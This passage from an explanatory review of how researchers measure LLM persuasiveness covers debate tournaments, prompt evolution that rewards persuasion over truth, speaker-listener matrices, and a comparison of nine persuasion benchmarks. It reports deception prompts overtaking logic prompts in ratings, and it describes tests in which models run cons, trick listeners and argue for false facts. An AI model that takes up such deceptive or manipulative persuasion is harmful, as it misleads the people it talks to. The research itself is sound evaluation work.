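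Carro and colleagues suggest that arguing against one's beliefs takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments, as lying does in people. The judge's decisions suggest a simpler explanation, that it tended to favour one stance on each question whichever model argued it. The judge ruled on each question 24 times, with the debaters swapping sides, and chose the same stance 84.5% of the time on average. Random choices would give about 58%, because the figure counts whichever stance won more often. Between equally skilled debaters, a stance that wins 84.5% of the time has an advantage of about 295 Elo points, three times the gap between o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.

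If the judge shared most of the debaters' moral views, the debaters would win more often when defending those views, even with worse arguments. This would explain both findings. Nobody measured the judge's views, so the tournament can't separate the effect of a debater's conviction from the effect of the judge's agreement. Questions on which the judge and the debaters disagree would be a better test.

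When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the 290 debates in five of the six pairings. Debaters who could choose their side often abandoned their prior view when told that the judge disagreed with it, so a rating from such debates would partly measure how well a model picks the side the judge already favors.

### Rewarding persuasion or truth

Researchers can also use tournaments to choose which speakers to keep. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) used Swiss tournaments to improve debate prompts over 20 generations, with the same kind of reading questions as Khan and colleagues. The researchers started with 35 prompts in seven styles, such as logic, flattery and deception. After each tournament, they discarded the lower-rated half of each style and had a language model write new variants of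 the rest.

They ran the process with two kinds of rating. The *persuasion rating* was an ordinary Elo rating for winning debates. The *truth rating* scored two opposing prompts as a team, which succeeded if the judge found the correct answer:

log-odds of a correct judgment = team's rating − question's difficulty

This formula has the same form as the speaker-listener model, with a question's difficulty in place of a listener's resistance.

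Reedi and colleagues compared the two methods with three sizes of Qwen 2.5 and with 3, 5, 10 or 100 training questions. Judges were often more accurate on the training questions with prompts chosen for truth. But in 10 of the 12 combinations of model size and question count, their accuracy dropped less on new questions with prompts chosen for persuasion, and the difference was up to 13.9 percentage points. On new questions, judges were often at least as accurate with the persuasion prompts as with the truth prompts.

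Most of these comparisons used ten questions or fewer, so the choice of questions could have had a large effect. A smaller drop can also result from lower accuracy in training, so accuracy on new questions is the better measure. The two methods also differed in more than their goal, because a team's rating doesn't show how much each of its two prompts contributed.

In one run, persuasion ratings correlated strongly (0.89) with judge accuracy on new questions. However, Reedi and colleagues included a style they deliberately kept bad as a control, which widens the range of prompts and tends to raise the correlation. In another run, the deception prompts overtook the logic prompts in the last two generations. Dishonest tactics can therefore earn high persuasion ratings even if higher ratings go with better judgments on average, and Reedi and colleagues advise against using these ratings alone.

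### Pairing every persuader with every listener

In persuasion tests without an opponent, researchers can have every model try to persuade every model, including a copy of itself. The results form a matrix with speakers as rows and listeners as columns. The diagonal is informative, unlike in a contest with one winner, because a model can persuade its own copy at any rate from 0% to 100%.

*On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (Ju, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested persuasion with Falcon-3-7B, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o. A speaker tried to make the listener accept a false claim, such as that a writer who worked in Munich had worked in Paris. The study used 1,919 such claims.

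Falcon was the most successful speaker with the easily persuaded listeners (Qwen and another copy of Falcon), but Qwen did better than Falcon with GPT-4o and Llama, which were harder to persuade. This is the interaction in the example of P and Q, and no change of scale can remove it because the order of the two speakers reverses. With 1,919 facts, the sampling error in each cell would be about one percentage point. The overall winner is less clear, because Ju and colleagues call Falcon the strongest persuader but report that Qwen had the highest average success across listeners.

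The changes of mind were often shallow. When Ju and colleagues reworded the question, noticeably fewer listeners gave the false answer. A speaker's score therefore depends on how persuasion is measured as well as on the listener.

Roy (2025), in *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, paired nine open-weight models as persuaders and listeners, and gave each a persona with a background and opinions. Roy describes a "persuader–persuadable duality", in which strong persuaders were often easily persuaded themselves. Roy measured persuasion by how much the listener's spread of answers changed after hearing the argument. This measure ignores direction, so a listener that moved away from the speaker's position would also count as persuaded. A listener whose answers vary at random would look persuadable too. Four of the nine models were different sizes of the same Qwen model, so the test had fewer than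 nine independent cases.

However, other tests have found a similar pattern. In Ju and colleagues' matrix, Falcon was good at persuading other models but was also easily persuaded, while Llama was poor at persuading and hard to persuade. In the fundraising contest from the previous section, the Qwen3-8B model that Sadab and colleagues trained to persuade also gave away far more money as the holder than the original model did.

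One possible explanation is that some models are more compliant than others. A compliant model will argue for a false claim when instructed to and may also give in when another model presses it, while a model with stronger safeguards may do neither. If so, these matrices partly measure models' willingness to take part.

### Nine methods and seven winners

In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) examined whether different persuasion tests agree on which models are most persuasive. They adapted nine published methods to a common setup and ran them on the same 15 models, from Llama-3.2-3B to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. GPT-4.1-mini was the listener in the seven methods that needed one, and GPT-4o was the judge in three.

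In three of the original methods, including Ju and colleagues' tests of persuasion strategies, each model tried to persuade itself. In the speaker-listener model, the resulting score is the model's strength as a speaker minus its own resistance as a listener, so a gullible model can look persuasive. Testing every model on the same listener removed this flaw.

The next table shows how each method's ranking correlates with the average ranking from the other eight methods and with general ability. Dementaviciute and colleagues measured general ability with a knowledge test and an instruction-following test. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

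| What the model had to do | Correlation with the other methods | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Justify choosing one of two arguments | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Win support for a social or political opinion | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| Rewrite a text to make it more persuasive | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Get the listener to say a secret word without noticing | 0.52 | 0.58 |
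| Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Argue for a wrong answer in a three-way debate | 0.39 | – |
| Act as a con artist and obtain money | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Convince the listener of a false fact | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Seven different models came first in at least one method. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in two and last in another. The average correlation between pairs of methods was only 0.25, and the highest was 0.73. The average excludes the three-way debate, which gave unstable rankings, partly because of a tight length limit. Including it lowers the average to 0.24.

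Random error explains little of the disagreement between methods. When Dementaviciute and colleagues randomly split each method's test items in half, the two halves ranked the models similarly, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.99 for the eight stable methods after adjusting for the shorter tests. Correcting for the remaining error raises the average agreement between methods only from 0.25 to 0.29. The choice of models matters more, since the 95% interval for the average agreement with a different set of 15 models is 0.00 to 0.50.

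Most methods put the smallest models near the bottom and disagreed about the rest. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten smaller models that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran on their own computers, and 0.00 among the five frontier models. The second figure is only a rough estimate because it is based on five models, but regulators and developers most need reliable ratings for frontier models.

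The type of task seemed to matter more than the scoring method. The five tests that didn't require manipulation correlated moderately with one another, at 0.56. The three stable tests of manipulation had an average correlation of 0.03 with one another and 0.06 with the other five. Dementaviciute and colleagues tried 18 ways of grouping the methods, including this one, and none remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of groupings. However, they cite a separate 2026 study by Zaman and colleagues, which ranked six models in six manipulation settings and found an average correlation of only 0.055.

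### When a model refuses to persuade

A model can score badly because its arguments fail or because it refuses to make them. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero, the same as an attempt with no effect. When they excluded refused and empty attempts, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34, so including them had lowered it by about a quarter.

Most of that effect comes from refusals by two models. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to play every game in which it had to trick the listener into saying a word, which accounts for more than half of the effect. Nearly all the rest comes from the con-artist test, which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B refused almost every time.

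The count also excludes indirect refusals. In the false-fact test, GPT-5.6 Sol rarely refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. Outright and indirect refusals together made up 12% to 84% of attempts, depending on the model, and models that refused more scored lower (correlation −0.81). The test's ranking therefore mostly reflected how willing each model was to argue for a falsehood.

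When GPT-5.6 Sol did argue for the false claim, it convinced the listener 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% for all the models. When only attempts to argue for the false claim were counted, the average correlation between this method and the other stable methods rose from −0.26 to 0.38. But models that often decline may agree mainly to defend harmless or plausible claims, which could also be easier to convince a listener of. A fair comparison would use only the claims that every model agreed to defend.

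A score that counts refusals as failures shows what a released model will do when asked, while one that leaves them out comes closer to showing what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. Developers can measure that ability more directly by testing a model before its final safety training.

### One fixed listener or several

Dementaviciute and colleagues left out tournament methods, such as social deduction games, because a model's result would depend on which other models took part. The effects of clones and weak opponents show that this is a real problem. If every model faces the same fixed listener instead, adding a model doesn't change the other models' scores.

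But the scores still depend on which model is the fixed listener. In seven of the methods, that model is always GPT-4.1-mini, and the results can't show whether another listener would reverse the order. The listener's instructions also affect the scores. In the harmless-request test, GPT-4.1-mini accepted almost everything until Dementaviciute and colleagues told it to resist.

They checked a second listener, Claude Haiku 4.5, on 20 items from each of two tests, which were about opinions and harmless requests. Its rankings had correlations of 0.77 and 0.83 with the originals. Repeating part of each test with the *same* listener gave 0.85 and 0.72, so changing the listener had about as much effect as running the test again. This supports their choice for those two tests. They did not repeat the false-fact test with another listener, and Ju and colleagues found that Falcon and Qwen changed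 places in that kind of task.

Organisers could avoid both problems by having every speaker face the same permanent panel of several listeners. New entrants still wouldn't affect one another's scores, and the matrix of results would show interactions between speakers and listeners. A panel of five would require five times as many conversations as a single listener.

### Human audiences

The strongest evidence that AI can persuade people comes from experiments on people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The con-artist test also measures donations, but from a model given an imaginary $100. A high score on that test doesn't show that a person would give money, and a low score may only reflect a refusal.

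AI can be more persuasive than human experts even if a test ranks the AI models in the wrong order, so the human results don't validate the rankings from simulated listeners. Checking a ranking requires testing the same models on both human and simulated listeners. An earlier review by Dementaviciute and colleagues found that automated scores usually matched human judgments of argument quality well, but that the evidence was mixed for changes in belief or behaviour. In their 2026 comparison, they could check the judge against people for only one method. GPT-4o's verdicts on which of two texts was more persuasive matched 77% of 211 human verdicts for that method.

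General ability may also matter differently when the listener is a person. Dementaviciute and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment on political messages by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which larger models' advantage mostly disappeared after adjustment for basic competence, such as staying on topic. But the ranking from the opinion test's simulated listener correlated at 0.90 with general ability.

Experiments with people also need a different design, because a person who has changed their mind can't be reset for the next speaker as a simulated listener can. Researchers therefore assign each person to one speaker at random, so that every speaker faces about the same average resistance. An experiment needs about 1,600 people per speaker, or more than 23,000 for 15 models, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 50% and 55%.
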